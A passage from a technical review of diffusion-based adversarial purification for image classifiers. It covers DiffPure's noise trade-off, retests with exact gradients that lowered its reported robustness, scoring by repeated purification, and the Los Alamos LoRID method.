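Together they motivate the trade-off that governs DiffPure. If t* is too small, the perturbation survives. If it is too large, the content that determines the label disappears, and the denoiser invents a plausible image of something else. Nie and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10: standard accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. The best setting was about 0.075 for L2 attacks, 0.1 for L-infinity attacks and 0.15 for attacks that shift pixels around. (One sentence in the paper swaps the first two values, but its main tables and its explanation fit this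 order.)

Earlier purifiers required a similar choice of the number of steps for the energy-based model and the allowed change per pixel for PixelDefend. Some newer ones vary the amount of noise within an image. Divide-and-Conquer, a purifier tested in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, adds noise up to time 0.4 in the regions that most influence the model and up to 0.2 in the rest.

### How much the noise hides

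At t* = 0.1, the integral of β is 0.1095, so α is 0.896. DiffPure therefore multiplies the pixel values by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 is 0.063 on the −1 to 1 scale, and the multiplication reduces it to 0.059. The noise's standard deviation is more than five times the size of the perturbation in any single pixel value.

But the perturbation changes the output more than the noise meant to hide it does, because the perturbation's effects add up while the noise's effects mostly cancel. In the earlier linear predictor, with 3,072 inputs and weights of size 1, the perturbation moves the output by 3,072 × 0.059, or about 182. The noise moves it by about √3,072 × 0.32, or 18, which is a tenth as much.

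The same calculation for other time-steps shows how much noise it would take to hide the perturbation completely:

| t* | Image multiplied by | Noise standard deviation | Perturbation per value | Effect of perturbation ÷ effect of noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.062 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.059 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.056 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.040 | 2.8 |
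| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.018 | 1.0 |

The two effects become equal only at about t* = 0.5, where the noise is more than three times as large as the largest remaining pixel value. DiffPure used t* values of 0.075 to 0.15 for its main CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests. At those settings, noise alone does not erase the perturbation, so much of the purification must come from the denoiser. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) makes the denoiser optional, but it replaces Gaussian noise with noise that a network has learned to shape for the task.

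The denoiser has never seen an adversarial perturbation, so how does it remove one? An example that Nie and colleagues used to check their gradient calculations helps to explain this. Suppose the clean data are single numbers from a bell curve with variance σ². Their formula for the reverse process implies that the share of a perturbation that survives both steps is

σ²α / (1 − α + σ²α).

At t* = 0.1, 90% of the perturbation survives if the clean data have a standard deviation of 1, but only 8% survives if they have a standard deviation of 0.1. The denoiser pulls unusual values towards the average more strongly when the clean data vary less, because those values are then more likely to be noise.

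The same reasoning applies roughly to patterns of pixels, although images don't follow a bell curve. The denoiser will probably remove patterns that are rare in clean photographs, such as faint speckle, and keep common ones. It will probably also remove real detail that resembles speckle. An attacker who knows about the purifier can choose a perturbation made of patterns the denoiser tends to keep.

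### What closer distributions do not guarantee

The first theorem compares whole collections of images, so it implies little about any particular one. If a photograph and its attacked version are both noised to t* = 0.1, each becomes a cloud of possible noisy images, and the centres of the two clouds are about ten standard deviations apart. Someone who had both images before the noise was added could tell which one a noisy image came from with less than one error in a million. The theorem shows that more noise would bring the clouds closer, but not how close they are at any given t*.

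Matching distributions don't guarantee correct labels either. In a collection with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, an attack could turn every cat photograph into a perfect dog photograph and vice versa without changing the overall distribution. The divergence would be zero, but every label would be wrong. A small perturbation can't do this to photographs, but the theorem's assumptions don't rule it out.

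*LoRID* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for diffusion in discrete steps. It makes the same distinction and analyses single images separately. DiffPure's two explanations are that purified images move closer to the clean originals and that their distribution moves closer to the clean one. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats both as hypotheses to test by measurement.

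### The results reported in 2022

Nie and colleagues needed the gradient through the whole reverse process to attack DiffPure with full knowledge of it. The usual method stores every intermediate step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. They instead used the adjoint method, which keeps memory use constant by solving a second equation to reconstruct the intermediate states. The gradient is accurate only if the numerical solution is accurate too. They ran two versions of AutoAttack, one of which is designed for random defences and used 20 EOT samples per step, and reported the lower robust accuracy.

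On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with t* = 0.1, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% and a standard accuracy of 89.02%. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture had 65.24% and 87.50%. Ordinary classifiers of this type label about 95% of unattacked images correctly, so purification lowered standard accuracy by around six points. For L2 attacks of size up to 0.5, DiffPure's robust accuracy was close to that of the best adversarial training, at 78.58% against 78.32% on the smaller of two networks and 80.60% against 81.44% on the larger.

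On ImageNet at 4/255, with t* = 0.15, robust accuracy was between 40.93% and 44.39% for three classifiers:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best adversarial training (robust) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 39.25% |
| DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

The three-point lead on ResNet-50 is weak evidence because the test used 512 images and DiffPure's score varied by about two points. The adversarial training figure for DeiT-S comes from another paper, so it wasn't measured on the same images as DiffPure's.

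Nie's team presented protection against unseen attacks as a major advantage over adversarial training. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with t* = 0.125 and three kinds of attack, including StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values:

| Defence | Standard accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training on L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
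| Adversarial training on L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure has the highest score in every column, and its lead is clearest against attacks that the other defences were not trained on. However, the adversarial training figures come from earlier papers and aren't the strongest available. The L-infinity network scores 49.0% here, while the best adversarially trained network in the main comparison, which had a different architecture, scores 65.24%.

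DiffPure scored 81.40% against BPDA with EOT, compared with 70.01% for the purifier of Yoon and colleagues. This attack was used because attacking earlier purifiers with exact gradients was too computationally demanding. DiffPure scored about 11 points lower under AutoAttack with the same settings, so the older purifiers' scores are probably too high as well.

AutoAttack, run without accounting for the purifier, reduced the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%, but accuracy with DiffPure was 89.58%, about the same as on unattacked images. An attack that tried only to make the purifier distort the image reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 85.04%. The same method reduced it to 75.91% when aimed at the purifier and classifier together.

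### Random and deterministic denoising

The reverse process has a deterministic counterpart, which adds no fresh noise on the way back:

dx = −½β(t)[x + s(x, t)] dt.

Deterministic denoising produces the same overall distribution of images as random denoising when it starts from correctly noised data. When Nie and colleagues used it in place of random denoising, standard accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. The initial noise was random in both cases, so the 31-point drop comes from the change in denoising. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to a less random defence being easier to attack.

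That leaves open whether randomness removes more of the perturbation or just makes the attacker's gradients less useful. The bell-curve example suggests that at least part of the benefit comes from removing more of the perturbation. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and t* = 0.1, the deterministic process leaves 28% of the perturbation and the random one leaves 8%. The deterministic process maps each noisy value to one fixed clean value, so it preserves more of the differences between inputs. The random process replaces some of those differences with new noise. This calculation doesn't depend on how good the attack is, but it doesn't show how much of the 31 points comes from this effect.

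Later tests with stronger attacks cut the 2022 figures substantially.

### Speed and colour

Nie and colleagues named slowness as one of DiffPure's two major limitations and concluded that the method was unsuitable for real-time use. On one graphics processor, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it at t* = 0.1, about 190 times as long. An ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds at t* = 0.15. The time grows in proportion to t*, because each denoising step requires another run of the diffusion network.

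Faster ways to run the reverse process have since eased this problem. *ADBM* (2024) found that using fewer reverse steps with the DDIM sampler slightly lowered standard accuracy but did not significantly affect robustness. Some purifiers in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* use only two or four network evaluations. For a physics surrogate that runs in milliseconds, ten seconds of purification would remove most of the speed advantage that makes it useful for live monitoring, though the total time would still be far shorter than the 45-minute simulations in the reactor study.

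The other limitation, according to Nie's team, is that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours and DiffPure can't defend against colour-related corruptions. The bell-curve example may explain some of these failures. Photographs differ widely in overall tint, so a shift in tint looks like normal variation, and the denoiser would do little to undo it.

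## Retests that lowered the reported robustness of diffusion purifiers

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Later tests of the same purifier measured between 45% and 50%, and tests that purified each attacked image several times measured as little as 17%. The early attacks had used inaccurate gradients, and most tests had scored each attacked image on a single random purification.

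### Gradients through a hundred steps

A white-box attack on DiffPure requires a gradient through all 100 denoising steps. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate that gradient, keeps every step in memory, and the 40-gigabyte processor Lee and Kim used had room for only 20 steps.

The adjoint method, which Nie's team had used to save memory, reconstructs the intermediate images with small errors that can build up from step to step. If the resulting gradient points the wrong way, the attack fails and the purifier looks robust even if it isn't.

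To attack DiffPure, Lee and Kim replaced its 100 denoising steps with 20 longer ones and backpropagated through those, which gives the exact gradient of a slightly different purifier. They then tested the attacked images on the original 100-step purifier. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% when PGD with EOT used the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used the shortened process. Using even fewer steps weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 50.12% with ten steps and 62.93% with four.

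The clearest evidence against the adjoint method comes from the deterministic version of DiffPure. Lee and Kim ran it in ten steps, few enough to backpropagate through the whole purifier. With the same purifier, attack and budget, its robust accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with the exact gradient.

They found similar drops in other defences, some of which earlier papers had tested only with BPDA:

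| Defence | Earlier gradient method | Robust accuracy | With direct backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| DiffPure, deterministic | Adjoint | 70.47% | 35.96% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Purifier of Yoon and colleagues | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |
| SODEF | Adjoint | 57.76% | 49.28% |

DISCO predicts a clean colour value for every pixel, and SODEF adds a block meant to draw nearby inputs towards the same stable point. SODEF's underlying classifier scored 53.69% without any defence. Relative to that score, SODEF lowered robustness by about four points, although it had seemed to raise it by four.

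Random denoising's lead over deterministic denoising also shrank in tests with the better gradients. The lead was 31 points in Nie's tests, 11 in Lee and Kim's, and under 5 in *ADBM*, which backpropagated through the full process and measured 45.83% for random denoising and 41.21% for deterministic. Most of the original 31 points probably came from the random version being harder to attack rather than from its removing more of the perturbation.

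*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) deals with the memory problem by storing only the image after each step and recomputing the steps one at a time during backpropagation. Memory use then stays almost constant however long the process is. Because a gradient can also shrink to nothing or grow without limit over thousands of layers, the paper adds a second goal to the attack at intermediate steps, which is to push each partly denoised image away from the noised image at the same step.

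DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88% on CIFAR-10, almost exactly Lee and Kim's figure. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell from 40.93% to 28.13% with the ResNet-50 classifier and from 44.39% to 31.25% with WideResNet-50-2.

### How guidance weakened GDMP

GDMP, a guided purifier published in the same month as DiffPure, purifies an image four times, using less noise each time than DiffPure does. During denoising, it also pulls the image towards the original input to preserve the content that determines the label, but that input also contains the perturbation.

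Lee and Kim compared two versions of this guidance against no guidance. One measures closeness by squared pixel differences, and the other by structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

| Guidance | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD with EOT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
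| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance raised standard accuracy, but robust accuracy under the stronger attack fell sharply. A designer who relied on BPDA would have chosen structural similarity guidance, because it raised standard accuracy by six points and appeared to reduce robust accuracy very little. Evaluating with a weak attack can therefore lead designers to choose a worse defense, as well as inflate its reported robustness.

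### Why AutoAttack did worse than PGD

DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT, even though AutoAttack is usually at least as strong as plain PGD. Both attacks used the shortened process and averaged 20 purifications per step, so memory limits and numerical error don't explain the gap. PGD took 200 steps to AutoAttack's 100, which may explain some of it.

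Randomness probably explains much of the rest. AutoAttack's versions of PGD adjust their step size according to whether the loss improves, and a lucky draw of noise can look like an improvement. AutoAttack also normally stops attacking an image once the classifier mislabels it, but with a random purifier, the next purification may give the right label. Kang and colleagues therefore kept attacking mislabelled images to make further mistakes more likely.

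Two observations support this explanation. The gap between the attacks widened as Lee and Kim increased the amount of noise the purifier added. A later test also lowered DiffPure's score to 48.05% using AutoAttack with only ten steps but exact gradients averaged over 128 purifications instead of 20.

DiffPure lost its lead over adversarial training in the retests. In 2022 it beat the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture by about five points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In Lee and Kim's comparison it trailed by about 19 points under PGD, with robust accuracy of 46.84% against 66.01%. On ImageNet the two were nearly equal, at 38.71% and 39.11%. DiffPure's L2 result held up better in the same study, at 79.45% for a budget of 0.5, but DiffAttack reduced it to 64.06%.

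Lee and Kim also tested their own purifier, which applies eight rounds of gradually increasing noise and averages over ten runs. It reached 55.82% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nine points above DiffPure but still below adversarial training. These tests require a lot of computation. A PGD attack on a purifier with 30 network evaluations would have taken one processor almost ten days.

### One random purification is a poor test

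DiffPure draws new noise on each run, so the classifier can label the same attacked image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Most early tests purified the final attacked image once and recorded the result. This estimates the average accuracy of a single run, but it doesn't show whether every image fails occasionally or a few images fail every time.

Suppose each purification of a given image fails 10% of the time, and the runs are independent because each one draws fresh noise. Over ten runs, the chance that none fails is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so an attacker who needs only one failure succeeds 65% of the time. An attacker who has to win a majority vote needs at least six failures, which happens only about 0.015% of the time.

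| Chance that one run fails | At least one of ten fails | Six or more of ten fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | 0.015% |
| 30% | 97% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 85% |

Voting across runs helps while each run is more likely to be right than wrong. Once an attack pushes each run's failure rate above 50%, voting makes a wrong final answer more likely.

Worst-of-N accuracy is the share of images for which all N purifications lead to the right label. Majority-vote accuracy is the share for which the most common label is right. Single-run accuracy alone does not determine either one, because the chance of a wrong label varies from image to image.

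Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argued that defences should avoid randomness where possible, because an attacker who can try again benefits from every new draw and because randomness makes the defence harder to evaluate. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, applied this concern to diffusion purifiers. Their example is a laboratory door with facial recognition that allows five attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of fooling the system, it withstands all five with probability (1 − p)⁵.

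Wang and colleagues proved that a test tends to overstate this probability when it purifies each image fewer times than the attacker can try. With a single purification, the estimate of p for each image can only be 0 or 1. An image that fails 10% of the time usually passes the test, and the tester records it as safe for any number of attempts.

In one retest of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, using an attack at 8/255, a single run classified 42.54% of images correctly on average, but only 22.66% were classified correctly in all ten runs. Another 46.3% were classified correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

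Some of that difference occurs even without an attack. On unattacked images, DiffPure had an average accuracy of 90.98% and a worst-of-ten accuracy of 76.56%, which means it mislabeled almost a quarter of them at least once in ten tries. If every image had the same 9% chance of failure on each try, worst-of-ten accuracy would have been only 39%, so the mistakes were concentrated on a minority of difficult images.

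The problem was much worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. Without any attack, average accuracy with DiffPure was 53.18% and worst-of-ten accuracy was 26.52%. The purifier seems to erase finer distinctions more easily, which is a concern for scientific uses that depend on small differences.

### DiffBreak's exact gradients

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) combined repeated purification with a check of the gradients. Like DiffAttack, it stored the intermediate images and recomputed each step during the backward pass. It then confirmed that every recomputed image exactly matched the original.

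That check mattered because small software faults could ruin the gradient. In one case, rounding could make the program that ran the purifier and the program that recomputed its steps represent time slightly differently, and the discrepancy grew over 100 steps. On a test image at DiffPure's usual setting, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient. They also found that DiffHammer's code calculated gradients for long steps using images saved from short ones, so its scores probably overstated the purifiers' robustness.

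Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images from each dataset with up to 100 AutoAttack steps. For scoring, they purified each image ten times on CIFAR-10 and eight times on ImageNet, where memory was tighter. The perturbation budgets were the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Purifier and classifier | Dataset | Standard accuracy, one run | Worst-of-N accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
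| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 89.06% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | 74.22% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | ImageNet | 73.63% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | ImageNet | 69.14% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

The paper gives no error bars for these scores. With 256 images, the standard error is about two to three points, which is too large to tell whether DiffPure or GDMP is more robust on ImageNet, but the overall decline is clear.

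The fall from 89.06% to 17.19% exaggerates the effect of the attack, because the first figure is based on one purification and the second on ten. A fairer baseline is the 76.56% that Wang and colleagues measured for ten purifications without an attack, although they ran DiffPure with fewer denoising steps. From that baseline, the attack still causes a drop of nearly 60 points.

Exact gradients also made the specialised attacks less useful. When Kassis and colleagues rebuilt DiffAttack with their own gradient code, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the same as under AutoAttack. DiffHammer's method lowered that accuracy by 1.17 points, or three images out of 256, and did clearly worse than AutoAttack against GDMP. Most of the progress since 2022 seems to have come from calculating the gradient correctly, and little from new attack objectives.

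The "worst-of-ten" test was stricter than its name implies, because it purified ten copies of the image after every attack step and stopped at the first misclassification. An image could therefore be purified up to 1,000 times while its perturbation kept changing. In another test, Kassis and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 system for 20 steps and purified only the final image, 20 times. The system classified 35.16% of images correctly in all 20 runs, about twice the 17.19% in the main test. The shorter attack explains part of the difference, but the attack's extra chances to succeed in the main test probably explain some of it too.

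Stopping the attack at its first success can also lower the majority-vote score. If each run fails on an image 30% of the time, a majority of ten runs fails only 4.7% of the time. But if the failure rate stayed at 30% for 100 attack steps, at least one losing vote would be almost certain. The scores therefore apply to an attacker who can keep submitting altered images and watching the results, and are too pessimistic for one who prepares an image in private and can submit it only once.

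### MimicDiffusion and smooth perturbations

MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, starts from pure noise and generates a new image, using the input only to guide the denoising. This is meant to keep the perturbation from entering the new image directly. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well above that of any adversarially trained network.

The guidance is the gradient of the distance between the new image and the input. An attacker therefore needs the gradient of that gradient, which standard software discards by default. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original test lacked this second gradient and so had no meaningful gradient to follow. When they restored it and used 128 purifications, worst-of-128 accuracy was 2.73% and majority-vote accuracy was 25.78%. The majority-vote figure is the fairer comparison with 92.67%, because 128 chances to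 fail would lower the score of almost any random defence. By majority vote, MimicDiffusion was less robust than DiffPure.

The same team tried perturbations that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels. They limited these with a perceptual measure, which estimates how different two images look to a person, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. DiffPure and GDMP kept at most 3.13% accuracy under majority voting, across two datasets and five classifiers. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure kept only 0.78%.

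This fits the earlier bell-curve calculation, in which the denoiser kept common variation. Photographs contain many smooth changes in light and colour, so the denoiser removes little of a smooth perturbation. Temperature and pressure fields are often smooth too, so a purifier trained on them could have the same weakness.

### Is the purifier itself the weak point?

Kassis and colleagues reject the usual argument for diffusion purifiers, which is that the denoiser returns any input to the range of natural images, where the classifier works well. They argue that the denoiser is also a neural network, so a perturbation can mislead it into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. They support this with a theorem stating that an adaptive attack optimises the entire denoising process.

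The proof concerns Q(x), the probability that the classifier mislabels a purified version of x. One expression for Q(x) fixes the classifier's answer for each possible purified image and lets x determine how likely each image is. Another fixes the distribution of the purifier's random numbers and follows x through the purifier and classifier. Both expressions describe the same probability, so they have the same gradient. Averaging the ordinary attack gradient over many purifications therefore shows how to change x so that the purifier produces misclassified images more often.

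This justifies using EOT, but it doesn't show that purifiers are easy to break. The result holds for any sufficiently smooth random step placed before a classifier, including one that only adds noise, and it gives no lower bound on how far an attacker can raise Q(x) within a given budget. For example, a purifier that turned every input into the same grey square would satisfy the theorem even though no attack could change its output.

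The proof also doesn't depend on flaws in the denoiser. In the bell-curve example, even a perfect denoiser lets most of a perturbation through when the clean data vary widely. The attack leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. The theorem describes it as modifying them only to express that the network's behaviour depends on its input.

Some of the experimental evidence that purifiers are weak in practice comes from putting one in front of a classifier that is already robust. When Lee and Kim did this with an adversarially trained network, its robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% with a diffusion purifier, and to 52.97% when the purifier added noise for twice as many steps. Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop with another robust classifier, from 60.0% alone to about 52% with DiffPure on a single run.

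These results contradict the earlier hope that purification and adversarial training would reinforce each other. They are consistent with the purifier giving the attacker a new target. But purification also erases detail, and the robust classifiers had been trained on attacked images, not purified ones. The scores don't show how much each effect contributed.

### What defenders can reply

Majority voting recovers some of the lost robustness with a modest increase in running time, because a graphics processor can purify several copies at once. Kassis and colleagues measured 5.29 seconds for one CIFAR-10 purification, 6.54 seconds for ten and 26.53 seconds for 128. DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy rose from 35.16% with one purification to 39.45% with ten and 47.72% with 128. GDMP's rose from 8.59% to 32.81%.

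Some of that gain may come from the stopping rule, since a majority of 128 runs is much less likely to fail by chance than a single run. Lee and Kim measured accuracy only after the attack had finished. They found that averaging many runs raised standard accuracy by up to 8.17 points but left robust accuracy about the same. Voting clearly removes occasional mistakes, but the evidence that it resists a strong attack is mixed.

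Exact white-box attacks also require the weights of both networks, the details of the noise schedule and a lot of computation. One gradient calculation with ten purifications took about 17 seconds, so 100 steps against a single image would take nearly half an hour. In the DiffAttack study, attacks that used only the system's outputs were far less effective, and DiffPure kept about 83% accuracy against two of them.

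This reply is weaker if the laboratory uses a public diffusion model, as Nie's team did, because an attacker can download the same weights and do the slow calculations in advance. The surviving 83% comes from images with 3,072 input values. Searching without gradients is much easier with few inputs, and the attack on the reactor models, which had 102, succeeded that way.

The 3.13% result for smooth perturbations cannot be compared with scores at the usual budget of 8/255, because the perceptual measure lets individual pixels change by more than that. A defence could fail this test and still do well within the budget its designers chose. However, Nie and colleagues argued for DiffPure partly on the grounds that it resists unfamiliar attacks, and smooth perturbations are a fair test of that claim.

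### Choosing a score for a laboratory

For a laboratory that purifies each input once and uses the result, the most relevant measure is average single-run accuracy under attack, the share of attacked inputs it can expect to get right if the attacker has one chance at each. Most estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are between 42% and 51%, depending on the classifier and the attack. Kassis and colleagues object that a few fragile images can dominate this average, which is a good reason to also report how failures are distributed.

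Worst-of-N accuracy is the better guide if a single wrong answer can cause harm and the attacker can try repeatedly. N should be at least the number of tries. Continuous monitoring can give the attacker repeated tries even when the laboratory runs the predictor only once per reading. If a false sensor reading persists and each purification has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous error, a system that runs every minute has a 76% chance of at least one such error in a day.

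For a laboratory that classifies by vote over many runs, the relevant score is majority-vote accuracy measured with the number of runs it will use. A test with 128 purifications would overstate accuracy for a laboratory that can run only ten.

The retests all used image classifiers, whose labels can be combined by majority vote. Predicted numerical fields can be averaged instead. For one output value, let b be the average error over all possible purifications and v the variance of the prediction from run to run. The expected squared error is b² + v for one run and b² + v/N for the average of N runs. If b is 3% and the standard deviation √v is 4%, a typical single-run error is 5%, and averaging ten runs reduces it to about 3.3%. More runs cannot bring it below 3%, and an attacker who knows the laboratory averages its predictions will try to increase b.

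## LoRID, the Los Alamos purifier built from many short rounds

Adding more noise hides more of a perturbation but also destroys more of the image. LoRID (Low-Rank Iterative Diffusion) tries to ease this trade-off by replacing one long round of noising and denoising with many short ones. Geigh Zollicoffer, Minh Vu and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory presented it at the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. *LoRID* reports a robust accuracy of 59.14% on CIFAR-10 in a white-box test. That is about 12 points above DiffPure and about 4 points above a more comparable baseline, a one-round purifier with the same kind of diffusion model.

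### The algorithm

LoRID uses the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues, which has 1,000 separate steps where DiffPure has continuous time. It has two settings, the number of steps per round and the number of rounds, and it works as follows:

1. An optional Tucker decomposition rebuilds the image from a limited set of common patterns.
2. The purifier adds noise up to a low step number, such as 20.
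3. The diffusion model removes the noise one step at a time, adding a little fresh noise as it goes.
4. The purifier repeats steps 2 and 3 on its own output until it has done all the rounds, then passes the image to the classifier.

The main white-box test on CIFAR-10 used 24 rounds of 20 steps. With the standard noise schedule, each round adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.076 to pixel values between −1 and 1. This is slightly more than 0.063, the most an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value. DiffPure's single round adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32.

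The paper uses t in two senses. In the theorems and pseudocode, t is the total number of steps, divided among the rounds. In the results, it must be the number of steps per round, because dividing 20 steps among 24 rounds would give each round less than one.

Earlier methods also purified images repeatedly. GDMP purified each image four times, and Lee and Kim used eight rounds, four to step 30, two to step 50 and two to step 125. The Los Alamos team used more rounds, typically 10 to 40, and tried to prove why they should help.

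The LoRID paper also reports that the method runs 2.3 times as fast as DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 times as fast on ImageNet. LoRID's CIFAR-10 setting needs 480 runs of the denoising network, compared with DiffPure's 100, so any time saved there must come from faster runs.

### Tucker decomposition

A table of numbers has low rank if a few patterns are enough to build it. If every row is a multiple of the same row, for example, that row and a list of multipliers describe the whole table. Tucker decomposition extends the idea to arrays with more than two dimensions. It finds a small set of patterns along each dimension, plus a small core array that specifies how to combine them.

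For CIFAR-10, the team cut each image into 81 overlapping patches of 24 by 24 pixels in three colours. They used 50,000 images to learn 56 patterns across the patch positions, 3 across the colours, and 16 each for the height and width of a patch. The purifier describes a new image using only these patterns, which reduces 139,968 patch values to a core of 43,008. It then rebuilds the patches and merges them into an image.

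Anything that doesn't fit the patterns disappears, including part of the perturbation and some real detail. If TF is this operation, x the clean image and a the perturbation, then

‖x − TF(x + a)‖ ≤ ‖x − TF(x)‖ + ‖TF(a)‖.

The first term on the right is the damage to a clean image, and the second is what remains of the perturbation. According to the paper's theorem, the step improves the error bound only if their sum is smaller than ‖a‖. The damage is the same however weak the attack is, so the step should help only against large perturbations.

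The measurements fit this. They come from purifier-blind attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Budget (L-infinity) | Robust accuracy without Tucker | Robust accuracy with Tucker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 88.39% (5 rounds of 39 steps) | 88.12% (2 rounds of 40) |
| 16/255 | 85.86% (8 rounds of 49) | 86.23% (5 rounds of 42) |
| 32/255 | 69.87% (12 rounds of 49) | 78.04% (9 rounds of 48) |

The 8-point gain at 32/255 is far too large to be sampling error. But the number of rounds also changed, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the decomposition. The team also used different settings for each attack budget, but a laboratory wouldn't know the size of an attack in advance.

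None of the white-box scores includes the Tucker step, the "low-rank" part of LoRID. This is a serious gap because the step is linear and its patterns are fixed. An attacker who knows the patterns could build a perturbation from them, and the step would remove very little of it. The headline results, including the 88.39%, also exclude this step.

### The error bounds

The theorems limit how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. For one round to step t, the bound is

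E‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ M(t) + δ(t) + ‖a‖,

and for L rounds of t/L steps each it is

E‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ L·[M(t/L) + δ(t/L)] + ‖a‖.

M(t) is the smallest average squared error that any denoiser could achieve from an image noised to step t. The actual network adds an error δ(t). The second bound comes from summing the errors of the separate rounds.

*LoRID* illustrates the difference with data that follow a bell curve with variance 1. For these data, M(t) = 1 − ᾱ(t), where ᾱ(t) is the share of the signal's variance left at step t. In the standard schedule, β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, so ᾱ is 0.026 at step 600 and 0.960 at step 60. One round to step 600 has an error term of 0.97. Ten rounds to step 60 also take 600 denoiser calls, but their total error term is 10 × 0.040, or 0.40. The team concluded that many short rounds are better than one long one.

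However, both bounds include the full size of the perturbation, ‖a‖. Like DiffPure's bound, they limit the damage purification can do but don't show that it removes any of the attack. Both are smallest when the purifier does nothing.

The formulas also mix units. M(t) is a squared error, but every other term is a length. Taking square roots to make the units match reverses the comparison. The long round then contributes √0.97, or 0.99, while ten short rounds contribute √0.040, or 0.20, each, for a total of 2.0. Adding lengths assumes the worst case, in which every round pushes the image in the same direction.

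Real errors are partly random and tend to cancel, so the actual error can be well below the bound. In the bell-curve example, where the error can be calculated exactly, an ideal denoiser that returns its best guess each time gives a mean squared error of 0.39 for the ten short rounds and 0.97 for the long one. The paper's conclusion is correct for this example, although the theorem doesn't prove it.

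### Equal denoiser calls, unequal noise

Both purifiers in the example make 600 denoiser calls, but they add different amounts of noise. Late steps add much more noise than early ones, with β about nine times as large at step 600 as at step 60. Ten rounds to step 60 add as much noise in total as one round to step 199. That single round has a mean squared error of 0.34, slightly lower than that of the ten short rounds, and needs a third of the denoiser calls.

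In this example, short rounds preserve the image because they add less noise, but less noise also covers less of the perturbation. The table shows how much this matters by applying, once per round, the earlier formula for the share of a perturbation that survives purification. It assumes an ideal random denoiser and the standard schedule. One column is for patterns that vary widely in clean data (standard deviation 1), and the other is for patterns that vary little (0.1).

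| Purifier | Denoiser calls | Survives, widely varying pattern | Survives, little-varying pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round to step 600 | 600 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Ten rounds to step 60 | 600 | 66% | under 0.001% |
| One round to step 199 | 199 | 66% | 1.9% |
| DiffPure on CIFAR-10 (one round to step 100) | 100 | 90% | 8% |
| LoRID on CIFAR-10 (24 rounds to step 20) | 480 | 87% | 0.002% |
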